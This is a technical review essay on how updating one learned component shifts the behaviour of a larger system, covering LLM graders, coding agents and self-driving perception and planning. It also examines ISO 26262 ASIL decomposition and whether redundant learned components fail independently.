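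Tests in *AgentSPEX* (2026) suggest that an update's effect also depends on the software around the model. The paper compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 in three coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit and run code. Each agent attempted 500 software problems with each model. With the newer model, one agent's success rate fell from 78.0% to 71.2%. The other two fell by 1.2 and 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The paper gives no margins of error, and the agent with the smallest change was the researchers' own.

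### When the updated model is a grader

Some of the largest measured shifts come from language models that grade people's work, where the unchanged downstream component can be as simple as a pass mark. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using the official form and its scale from 1 to 4. A score of 3 or 4 counts as favouring acceptance.

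Claude Opus 4.6 gave such scores to 82% of the papers in the main sample, and Opus 5.5 to 12%. Human reviewers did so in 31% of their reviews. In a larger test on 183 randomly drawn papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points between these two versions. On 60 papers, it fell by 53 percentage points between two versions of Google's Gemini. No paper moved up. Running the same version twice changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance does not explain the difference. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers did not remove the difference.

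If a conference had chosen its pass mark to suit the old Opus version, switching to the newer one would make it reject most of the papers it used to accept. The update still looks acceptable by other measures. The newer version was closer to the human reviewers than the old one, and the two versions ranked another set of 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73.

A newer version of a grader can be more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as graders of research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient, while the evidence that the new Gemma version was stricter was only suggestive. The new Mistral version was also more lenient on average, but the main effect, which the average does not show, was that 93% of the scores had the same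 value, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed.

### Driving, where the shift runs both ways

In a driving system, the comparable experiment is to replace the perception or prediction model and leave the planner unchanged. Several studies described earlier did this in simulation. Detectors with better scores usually led to better driving, but prediction models with better scores did not reliably do so. These studies compared different designs or added artificial errors, and did not test successive versions of one supplier's model, so they are only indirect evidence about routine updates.

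In a car, changing a downstream model can also shift the inputs of an upstream one, because the car's movements affect what its sensors see next. Suppose engineers change only the planner, and the new one follows other vehicles one second behind instead of two. At 30 metres per second, the gap shrinks from 60 metres to 30. If both planners keep the gap steady to within a few metres, the old and new distances hardly overlap, and the total variation distance between perception's old and new input distributions is close to 1. A truck 2.5 metres wide blocks about 2.4 degrees of the camera's view at 60 metres and 4.8 degrees at 30, so the unchanged perception model has to find pedestrians with the truck hiding twice as much of the view.

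A developer who tests perception only on recordings of human driving has to assume that any reasonable planner changes what the sensors record only slightly. This assumption saves the developer from collecting new drives whenever the planner changes. It is plausible for average detection scores, because a car looks much the same from 30 metres as from 35.

It becomes less plausible over time because small differences accumulate. If a new planner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing differently from the old one at each decision, independently, and makes ten decisions a second, it will make at least one different choice within the first minute in 45% of drives. Each such choice can lead to different scenes.

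The evidence on prediction also contradicts the assumption. Most of the mismatch that Tran and colleagues found between prediction accuracy and driving quality came from measuring accuracy on recordings instead of during the system's own drives. More recent results for planners in *iPad* and *WorldOcc* are consistent with this.

Perception may be less sensitive than prediction to a change in the planner. Schreier and colleagues' results for detectors do not settle this, because they scored each detector on drives in which it was already running. But a safety case depends on rare failures, and a change that has little effect on the average scene can still have a large effect on those failures. Engineers who change the planner therefore need new evidence about perception too, even though perception runs before the planner and its code is the same.

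### Can training or calibration contain the shift?

*Compatibility training* tries to prevent *negative flips*, where a new model gets wrong what the old model got right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains that developers can use *distillation*, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one's outputs, or combine several models in an *ensemble*. Xie and colleagues defined the goal as training the best new model whose rate of negative flips is zero or at most a fixed constant. To make training practical, they replaced this limit with a distillation term in the training objective, which discourages negative flips but doesn't guarantee a maximum rate on new data.

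*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses one cause of flips in classifiers. An example's *margin* is roughly its distance from the boundary where the model's answer would change. If an update shrinks the margins of familiar classes, a slight movement of the boundary can flip even answers that the old model gave with confidence. The paper's training method tries to preserve those margins.

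Developers can also reduce flips without retraining by keeping part of the old model's output. Irankhah and Arif merged BM25's ranking with the new retriever's while still passing ten passages to the reader. On one collection, this cut lost questions from 97 to 23 but also reduced the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. On HotpotQA, taking passages alternately from the two rankings cut losses from 143 to 40 and increased the net gain from 604 to 669. Keeping all the passages from both rankings removes every negative flip by construction, but the reader may receive up to twice as much text, which can also change its answers.

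A system could instead send risky cases back to the old model, if engineers could identify them. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signals that identify these cases in five updates of open-weight language models. No single signal worked for all tasks and updates. The old model's low confidence was a fairly good predictor on one set of multiple-choice questions but close to useless on one set of programming problems, so negative flips are not simply the hardest cases. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model. Of three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net benefit, a 1.8-point rise in accuracy. They had chosen the signals for these examples after seeing the results.

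All these methods protect only the answers that the old model got right. In the four-region example, the update causes no negative flips, but the unchanged downstream model still loses a quarter of its accuracy because it relied on one of the old model's wrong answers. Preserving the old model's errors as well would protect *w*, but then the update would change nothing.

A detector is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the objects it reports with a confidence of 0.8 are real. Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating the outputs of upstream models so that confidence scores keep the same meaning after an update, but they did not test this. Results on essay graders give the idea some support. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that an update within one family of models moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Adjusting a grader using human scores on 30 to 100 essays corrected most of the error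 that such an adjustment can remove.

Calibration would probably restore a sensible pass mark for Guo's graders, but it would not restore the old ranking of the papers or separate the 93% of Mistral's scores that are identical. Two perception models can also miss different pedestrians even when both are perfectly calibrated.

### Testing, pinning and staged release

A *regression suite* is a fixed set of tests that developers repeat after each change. Even a small suite can catch a large shift. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a set of 20 essays detected four of five shifts between versions. Detecting smaller changes in a language model's answers requires many repetitions, as Xu and Wu found when they compared their results with a single run of each model. Across all their comparisons, including the direct update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 202 results were reliably worse. The single runs showed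 a change from right to wrong in only 87 of these. They also showed 88 other such changes, at least 34 of which were false alarms.

A test suite also has to cover the parts that did not change. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes experiments that trained separate skills into language models. The results suggest that after replacing one skill, developers should retest the skills they trained alongside it.

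The number of tests in a suite limits what it can show. If 3,000 independent cases produce no negative flips, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of negative flips is below about one in 1,000. That conclusion assumes the cases are typical of real use, which is hard to ensure if the update changes what the car encounters.

*Version pinning* avoids the shift by continuing to use one exact version. It works completely while that version is available, but a commercial provider can withdraw it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) collected 3,933 code changes on GitHub linked to models and services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already shut down. After correcting for unrelated changes, it estimates that developers made 82% of the real replacements after the shutdown date. Not all of these involved a broken product. In a hand-checked sample, 40% of the late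 replacements were repairs to a working service.

Longer notice seems to help developers replace models before they shut down. For Anthropic models with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of replacements came after the shutdown, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Replacing that service required developers to rewrite code instead of just changing a name, which may also have encouraged them to plan. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Pinning therefore often postponed the shift until developers had to accept it in a hurry, apparently with little testing.

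A carmaker that owns its perception model can keep using the same version indefinitely, but its known weaknesses, such as poor detection of cyclists at dusk, will remain.

In a *staged release*, developers first give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports that a company improved its multi-model systems much faster by replacing one model at a time and comparing the complete systems. Measurements of each model alone had missed problems, such as a model that met its own time limit but still made the whole system too slow.

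Staged release tests the updated model together with its unchanged neighbours in real conditions, which none of the other measures does. It limits how many people a bad update can harm, but it detects rare failures slowly. If 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they cover 30,000 hours in a month. If none of them crashes, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about one in 10,000 hours. By then the perception team may have another version ready, which would restart the count.

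## What does ASIL decomposition allow, and what do its critics object to?

Suppose a carmaker cannot show that its camera-based pedestrian detector meets a strict safety requirement. It could add a lidar detector and hold each detector to a less strict requirement. The car industry's formal rule for this, *ASIL decomposition*, lets engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant, lower-grade requirements, provided that sufficiently independent elements meet them. The rule is attractive for learned components because nobody knows how to develop a perception model to the highest grade. But it also makes the safety case depend heavily on showing that the two elements are independent enough.

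The rule appears in Part 9 of ISO 26262, the international standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the current one in 2018.

### How a hazard gets its grade

Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A, the least strict, to D. Engineers assign a level by rating each hazardous event on three scales.

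| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain |
| Exposure (how likely the car is to be in the situation) | E1: very low probability | E4: high probability |
| Controllability | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into a grade. Adding the three numbers gives the same results, as long as severity and controllability are at least 1. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is *QM* (quality management), meaning the company's ordinary development process is enough. Losing all braking in everyday traffic would probably rate S3, E4 and C3, which makes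 it ASIL D. An equally severe and uncontrollable event in an E2 situation would be ASIL B.

Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard. Every requirement they derive from the goal inherits its ASIL, and a requirement that serves several goals takes the highest of their ASILs, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains.

The ASIL sets requirements for two kinds of failure. *Random hardware failures* happen when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, so the standard includes numerical targets. *Systematic failures* come from mistakes in a specification, design or program, and recur whenever the same conditions do. For these, the ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must work. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counts 75 software development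 techniques in the standard. ISO recommends them more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. For example, it highly recommends running independent redundant software in parallel at ASIL D, but not at ASIL C.

### The permitted splits

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) lists the ways to split a requirement. Each resulting requirement is labelled with a letter in parentheses, which is the ASIL of the original safety goal.

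| Original grade | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) and A(D), or B(D) and B(D), or D(D) and QM(D) |
| C | B(C) and A(C), or C(C) and QM(C) |
| B | A(B) and A(B), or B(B) and QM(B) |

Engineers may choose higher grades than these and may split a requirement more than once. For instance, a C(D) requirement can become B(D) and A(D), which leaves three elements sharing the original D. Azevedo, Parker and colleagues summarise the scheme as arithmetic in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the parts must add up to at least the original grade.

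In ASIL decomposition, each of the new requirements must satisfy the original one by itself, because otherwise the two are not redundant. The elements that implement them must also be sufficiently independent. If one element performs a function and the other is a safety mechanism that monitors it, the safety mechanism should get the higher grade, since it is usually smaller and simpler. The targets for random hardware failures do not change, so a microcontroller with a QM(D) requirement still has to meet the hardware targets for D, as noted in a discussion under *Article #56* on a Japanese functional safety blog.

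ISO also notes that decomposition does not generally apply to whatever selects or switches between redundant channels. In a car with separate camera and lidar detectors, the fusion step that chooses between their outputs would probably fall under this exception and keep the full ASIL D, which is awkward if the fusion step is a learned model.

### Showing that two elements are independent

Engineers test for independence with a *dependent failure analysis*, a search for events that could make both elements fail. A *common cause failure* disables both at once, as when two computers share a power supply that fails. In a *cascading failure*, one element brings down the other, for example by overwriting its memory. Partitioning protects against many cascading failures but not against the loss of a shared power supply. If engineers split a requirement between two programs, they have to check independence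 for the whole system, because both programs may run on the same processor.

If the carmaker can't show that the two elements are sufficiently independent, both requirements keep the original grade. For an ASIL D requirement, the carmaker then has to develop two elements to ASIL D instead of one. Two copies of one program usually fail the test because they contain the same bugs, unless an analysis shows that they are sufficiently independent or that any common cause of failure would leave the car in a safe state.

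The clause on decomposition does not quantify how much independence is sufficient. According to BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the British publication of the second edition, ISO added guidance on dependent failures and an annex with a framework for identifying them.

### A braking example

Azevedo and colleagues apply the rule to an electric car in which each wheel has both a friction brake with an electric actuator and its own motor, which can also brake the wheel by generating electricity. For illustration, they grade a complete loss of braking as D and braking by the wrong amount as A.

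Braking is lost only if the friction brake and the motor both fail, so the ASIL D requirement can be split between them, for example as B(D) and B(D). But either device alone can cause the wrong amount of braking, so each must meet the full ASIL A requirement for that hazard. An analysis of a single wheel found 19 minimal combinations of failures that cause a loss of braking. Eighteen were pairs of failures, for which the requirement can be split, and the other was a single failure, which stays at ASIL D.

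The main reason for splitting is cost. Azevedo and colleagues use a rough scale on which an element costs 10 units at ASIL A, 20 at B, 40 at C and 50 at D, so two B elements cost less than one D element. The scale is based on anecdotal evidence that the largest jump in cost is from B to C.

Splits that work for one hazard can fail for another. Parker, Godof and colleagues, in *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, extend the example to four wheels and two batteries, one that powers the friction brakes and one that takes in the motors' electricity. If both batteries fail, the rear wheels lose braking. That hazard is graded C, so grading the batteries A and B would be enough. But the same two failures also disable the front wheels, and losing braking on all four is graded D. A and B add up to only 3, so the engineers need a different split. Across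 six hazards, Parker and colleagues found 11,573 minimal combinations of failures, too many to work through by hand, so they used software to find the cheapest valid set of grades.

They write that combinations of two or more failures show the independence that decomposition requires. That is true only within the model, which contains only the dependencies that engineers put into it. If the same flood could reach both batteries, the software would still list two separate failures unless someone had added the flood to the model. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, says that such analyses assume independent failures, "which is not always true".

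The motors are also not fully redundant with the friction brakes. Parker and colleagues mention that the motors cannot provide all the braking a car needs at high speed or when the battery is full. Engineers therefore cannot split a requirement for full braking between the motors and the friction brakes, because the motors cannot always meet it by themselves. They could split only a weaker requirement, such as a minimum deceleration that the motors can always achieve.

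### Misuse of the rule

Ward and Crozier (2012), in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, argue that "requirements decomposition" would be a better name. Engineers decompose a requirement, and the components may then receive lower grades. sakurai (2020), in the blog post *Article #299*, quotes their example of a question that engineers often ask but should not: how can an ASIL D safety goal be decomposed into ASIL B elements? Engineers who ask this are aiming for the lower grade and treating the components as building blocks before checking whether the architecture provides independent redundancy.

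Their example of a faulty split involves a car with four-wheel steering. The original ASIL D requirement is that a steering failure must not leave the car without directional control. Someone splits it into a C(D) requirement that the front wheels steer as commanded and an A(D) requirement that the rear wheels do the same. The grades add up correctly, but if the front wheels jam at full left lock, the rear wheels cannot keep the car on course, so neither requirement satisfies the original by itself. sakurai (2020), in *Article #303*, adds that both pairs of wheels take commands from the same control unit, so they are not independent either. A carmaker would make the same mistake if it split "detect pedestrians" into a camera requirement for daytime and a lidar requirement for night.

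Decomposition does not change the safety requirement on the overall system, which is why engineers keep the D in parentheses. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) still misdescribes decomposition as a "reduction of overall system safety requirements".

Another mistake is to multiply failure rates. If each of two elements fails once in a million hours, it is tempting to conclude that both fail once in a trillion. As sakurai points out, this can't be right even for hardware, because squaring a rate per hour gives a quantity per hour squared. The blog's corrected formula is

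rate of double failure ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × *T*

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two failure rates and *T* is the lifetime. Over 10,000 hours, two such elements have a double failure rate of about one in 100 million per hour, which is 10,000 times the naive figure. This assumes that the failures are independent and that nobody repairs the first one before the second occurs.

Even the corrected formula does not suit software. An ASIL B requirement on a program concerns how carefully people develop it, and two programs written from the same mistaken requirement will both fail whenever the mistake matters. Azevedo and colleagues say that engineers use ASILs for software because methods for estimating its probability of failure are immature. Without mature methods, it is also hard to explain why two ASIL B requirements should be equivalent to one ASIL D requirement. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard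 Analysis* criticizes standards for having presented such schemes "without any justification".

### Can learned components share a requirement?

Salay and colleagues found that many of the standard's techniques, such as testing values at the boundary of the permitted range, carry over to learned software. Others need adapting, and a few, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, make no sense for a neural network.

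The larger mismatch is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers specify a component completely and check each stage of the work against that specification, whereas a training set is always incomplete. A learned model will also make some errors even if its developers follow every step correctly. Two pedestrian detectors would each have to satisfy "detect every pedestrian in the car's path" independently, but developers know in advance that each will miss some. Careful work to ASIL B can prevent mistakes in the code around the model and in the handling of its data, but it does not show how many pedestrians the finished model will miss.

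Salay and colleagues nevertheless recommend redundancy. They think more or better training data alone is unlikely to reduce errors enough for high ASILs, so they would require some way of tolerating errors. They suggest, for example, using two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement as a sign that one may have failed. This can reveal a pedestrian that one recogniser misses, but not one that both miss, and only measurement can show how often both miss the same pedestrian.

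Another approach is to pair the learned component with a conventional monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that engineers can verify and presents the pairing as a case of ASIL decomposition. In the most convenient split, the monitor would be rated D(D) and the learned component only QM(D). That could work for a requirement that a short program can enforce, such as a limit on how hard the car brakes. But to keep the car from hitting a pedestrian the detector has missed, the monitor would need its own perception. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this perception may have to be learned too. In this split, it would also have to meet the highest grade.

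The monitor also needs a safe way to respond. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that the standard tacitly assumes a car is safe once a faulty function switches off, whereas an automated vehicle must keep operating. Where switching off is not enough, ISO requires engineers to show that the redundant elements are adequately available. A monitor that can only shut down perception would not meet this requirement in moving traffic.

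### Hazards from parts graded QM

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm object to treating QM components as irrelevant to safety. Their example is a driver-assistance feature that allows hands-free driving, but only on suitable roads and under the driver's supervision. A learned perception component classifies roads as suitable or unsuitable. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs manual steering.

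They graded this hazard QM in their analysis of malfunctions because the driver remains responsible for the car. They then analysed it under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken. They rated it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, ratings high enough for the standard to require an assessment of the remaining risk. Their remedy is to use several kinds of sensing to restrict the feature to suitable roads.

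The example shows how a hazard can be overlooked, but not how often this happens. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, for the sake of discussion, that the remaining risk was unacceptable. In the grading table they print, a hazard rated S2 and C2 gets QM only if its exposure is E1 or E2. With a higher exposure rating, the hazard in the example would have received an ASIL, so the gap depends partly on how the analysts judged exposure.

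Their argument is stronger for a component that is QM only because of decomposition. The hazard in their example had a low grade, but a perception model graded QM(D) helps prevent a hazard of the highest grade. If it and its D(D) partner both fail to detect the same pedestrian, there may be no other protection.

### How far the rule can be defended

Most of these objections concern engineers who ignore the rule's conditions. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) restates that the redundant requirements inherit the initial ASIL if the elements are not sufficiently independent. A carmaker that cannot show that its two detectors are independent therefore gets no reduction. The rule is conservative when used as written, and it would be unfair to blame it for the steering example, because that example breaks two of its conditions.

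This defence is convincing for conventional components, but for learned ones it depends on whether the analysis covers the right kind of dependence. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and excludes *nominal performance*, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is faulty. Two detectors could have separate processors, power supplies and development teams, and pass a dependent failure analysis limited to malfunctions. Both could still overlook a person lying in the road because neither training set contained such a case. Sari and Reuss propose extending dependent failure analysis to the technical shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers.

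### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

ISO 21448, the standard for *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers harm from inadequate performance, such as a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light, and from foreseeable misuse. Failing to detect a pedestrian therefore counts as a safety problem even if every part works as designed. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists a section on machine learning in one of ISO 21448's annexes, although *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

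Engineers who follow ISO 21448 divide risk between driving situations instead of splitting ASILs. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe the process, the engineers first decide how much risk is acceptable overall, for example no more than with a competent human driver. They then break this down into measurable targets for different classes of driving situation and test the system against them. One target might cover junctions at night. This process does not determine how much of the risk each of two detectors may contribute.

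ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to learned components. Engineers who use it allocate safety requirements to the AI system and revise them as development proceeds, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). ISO/PAS 8800 recommends redundancy, among other measures. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 starts too late, because it assumes that engineers have already used the two older standards to turn the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption is false for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under limited conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary.

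None of these papers describes a rule in ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800 for dividing a requirement between two learned elements. A carmaker that wants to do so has to start from the decomposition rule in ISO 26262, then make its own case that the two elements do not share performance weaknesses.

The decomposition rule may change. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) and ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) are both in force but marked for revision. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would appear in 2027 and include updates for AI. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened 12-week ballots on the drafts of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management, and Part 10, which contains guidelines. Part 9, which contains the decomposition rule, was at an earlier stage on 3 March, when ISO closed comments on its second working draft.

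## Do separately built learned components fail independently?

A carmaker that splits a requirement between a camera detector and a lidar detector needs to know how often both will miss the same pedestrian. *Failure correlation* is the degree to which two components fail on the same inputs more often than by chance. Condition 4 depends on this correlation, as does a popular argument that engineers can do far less testing if they test each detector separately. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has made that argument in the most detail.

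### The argument for testing each channel alone

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that causes a fatal accident at most once in a billion hours. They estimate the rate for human drivers at one in a million hours. Demonstrating the lower rate directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles. Changing even one line of the planning software would mean starting again, because the change might have introduced a new fault.

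For sensing, they propose three separately engineered subsystems, each based on a different technology. Each subsystem judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A *miss* is a dangerous situation judged safe, and a *ghost* is a safe situation judged dangerous. The majority can miss a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most *p*, and the misses are independent, the probability that a given pair both miss is at most *p*². There are three pairs and two kinds of mistake, so the probability of a wrong majority is at most 6*p*².

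The argument does not require perfect independence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call two failures *one-sided c-approximately independent* if

P(both fail) ≤ *c* × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

Independent failures satisfy this condition with *c* = 1, and a larger *c* allows more joint failures than chance would produce. The condition sets only an upper limit, so two subsystems may also fail together less often than they would by chance. The limit on wrong majorities becomes 6*cp*².

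With *c* = 1, this limit equals one in a billion when *p* is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake in 77,000 hours. Engineers would therefore need around 10⁵ hours of test data for each subsystem instead of 10⁹ hours for the whole system.

Mobileye extends the argument to updates. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a car with two channels, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. According to the company, developers can validate an update to either channel on tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. The difference is larger according to Mobileye's product page *True Redundancy*, which puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of hours for each update to a system that merges all its sensor data first. If this is right, engineers could replace the camera model and retest only the camera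 channel.

Two channels cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote, though. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, a miss requires both to fail, but one failure is enough to cause a ghost (a reported danger that isn't there), so the saving applies only to misses. Jack Weast of Intel and Mobileye accepts this trade-off in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020), because braking for a ghost causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were more concerned about ghosts, since hard braking at speed is dangerous when a car is close behind.

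### What a small correlation does

Weast gives each channel a target of one safety-relevant failure in 10⁴ hours. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 10⁸ hours, ten times better than the overall goal of one in 10⁷. The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) work out what happens if they do not. Suppose each channel fails with probability *p*. The correlation ρ between their failures is the excess of joint failures over *p*², divided by its largest possible value, *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives

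P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

When ρ is 0 the channels fail independently, and when it is 1 they always fail together. Dividing by *p* shows that when one channel fails, the other also fails with probability about ρ + *p*.

The table applies the formula to Weast's target of *p* = 10⁻⁴ per hour.

| Correlation ρ | Both channels fail, per hour | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
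| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁶ | about 100 times |
| 0.6 | about 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 times |

A correlation of 0.01, which would count as negligible in most sciences, makes joint failures here a hundred times as common as they would be if the components failed independently. Even a correlation of 0.001 would use up Weast's entire safety margin.

The constant *c* hides this sensitivity. For two channels with equal failure rates, *c* is about 1 + ρ/*p*. With *p* = 10⁻⁴, *c* is about 100 for a correlation of 0.01 and about 6,000 for a correlation of 0.6. "Approximately independent" is therefore a much stronger assumption than it sounds, and it gets stronger as the channels get more reliable.

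Gottschalk and colleagues also estimate that developers would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a perception system is much safer than human drivers. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Using two independent channels would reduce the number of images to about 52 million, which a carmaker could conceivably afford. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels would raise that number to about 37 billion.

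### Can tests show that the correlation is low enough?

To get most of the benefit of independence at *p* = 10⁻⁴, the correlation must be at most about 0.0001. Engineers could check this by collecting the lidar channel's failures and counting how many the camera channel shares. If it shared none, they would need about 30,000 lidar failures to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it shares fewer than one in 10,000. At one lidar failure in 10,000 hours, that takes 300 million hours, as long as testing the complete system directly against a target of 10⁻⁸.

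Gottschalk and colleagues get the same result from a standard formula for the uncertainty of a measured correlation. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so showing that ρ is no larger than *p* takes about *z*²/*p*² tests, where *z*² ranges from roughly 3 to 14, depending on the confidence required. Because *p*² is the target for the whole system, engineers must do all the testing that independence was supposed to save in order to prove independence.

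The smaller data set provides very little evidence about joint failures. In 100,000 hours, the lidar channel would fail about ten times. If the camera channel worked in all ten cases, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than 26% of lidar failures. The joint failure rate could then be as high as 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 2,600 times the rate expected if the two channels failed independently.

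This problem is older than learned components. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) of NASA considered three separately written versions of a program that run once a second and vote. Suppose tests show that each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the same test results allow anything from no system failures to about a 1% chance of failure per hour. Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical experiment could justify the assumption at the reliability that aircraft need, and that the informal arguments for it were too weak to justify it either.

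### Separate networks, shared mistakes

Engineers might still accept independence if separately trained networks usually had nearly uncorrelated errors. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this with pairs of small image classifiers that either recognised handwritten letters or sorted small photographs into ten categories of animals and vehicles. Some pairs learned from the same images, while others learned from two sets with no images in common. The researchers also varied the networks' design and random starting values, and ran each combination ten times.

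| Training images | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Different for each network | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Separate training data helped somewhat. Changing the design or the starting values made almost no difference, although the two designs differed by only one layer. So using two teams may achieve little if both train on the same recordings.

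The researchers then tried to reduce the correlation by adding a training penalty that discouraged each network from repeating the other's wrong answers. On the letters, a mild penalty reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A severe penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks made many more mistakes, and their average accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%. With five networks, the researchers could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the chance that at least one network was right also fell.

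Giving the networks different inputs worked better. The researchers took three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits and showed each of five networks a flat picture from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. Without any special training, the average correlation was 0.24. At least one of the five networks was right 97% of the time, but if their errors had been independent, that figure would have been close to 100%. Adding the penalty didn't help further. The researchers estimated that even the lowest correlations they found would reduce the required test data by at most a factor of ten.

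These are toy experiments, and Gottschalk and colleagues call them preliminary. Five views of one digit are much more alike than a camera image and a radar echo. The networks were also wrong on 8% to 34% of the letters and photographs, whereas a safety case concerns failures that happen once in thousands of hours. Rare errors may not be correlated to the same degree as common ones, and one result suggests they may be more correlated. When the researchers grouped the images by how uncertain the networks were, the correlation for networks with separate training data was about 0.25 among the most uncertain images, but close to 1 among those where both networks were confident. Both networks must have made few errors on the confident images, so the second figure is unreliable.

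A smaller experiment did use networks with quite different designs. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, compared a simple network with a more accurate one on 10,000 handwritten digits. The accurate network got 42 wrong, and on 19 of those the simple network gave the same wrong digit. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of images both got wrong would have been less than one. A system that treats agreement as confirmation would have accepted all 19 wrong answers.

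### Programs written by separate people

Software engineers had the same hopes for *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested these hopes in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss their work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that the screening would not filter out common faults.

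Knight and Leveson then ran a million further tests. Six of the 27 programs had no failures, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

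They argued that people who work separately still tend to make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When asked which parts had been most difficult, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

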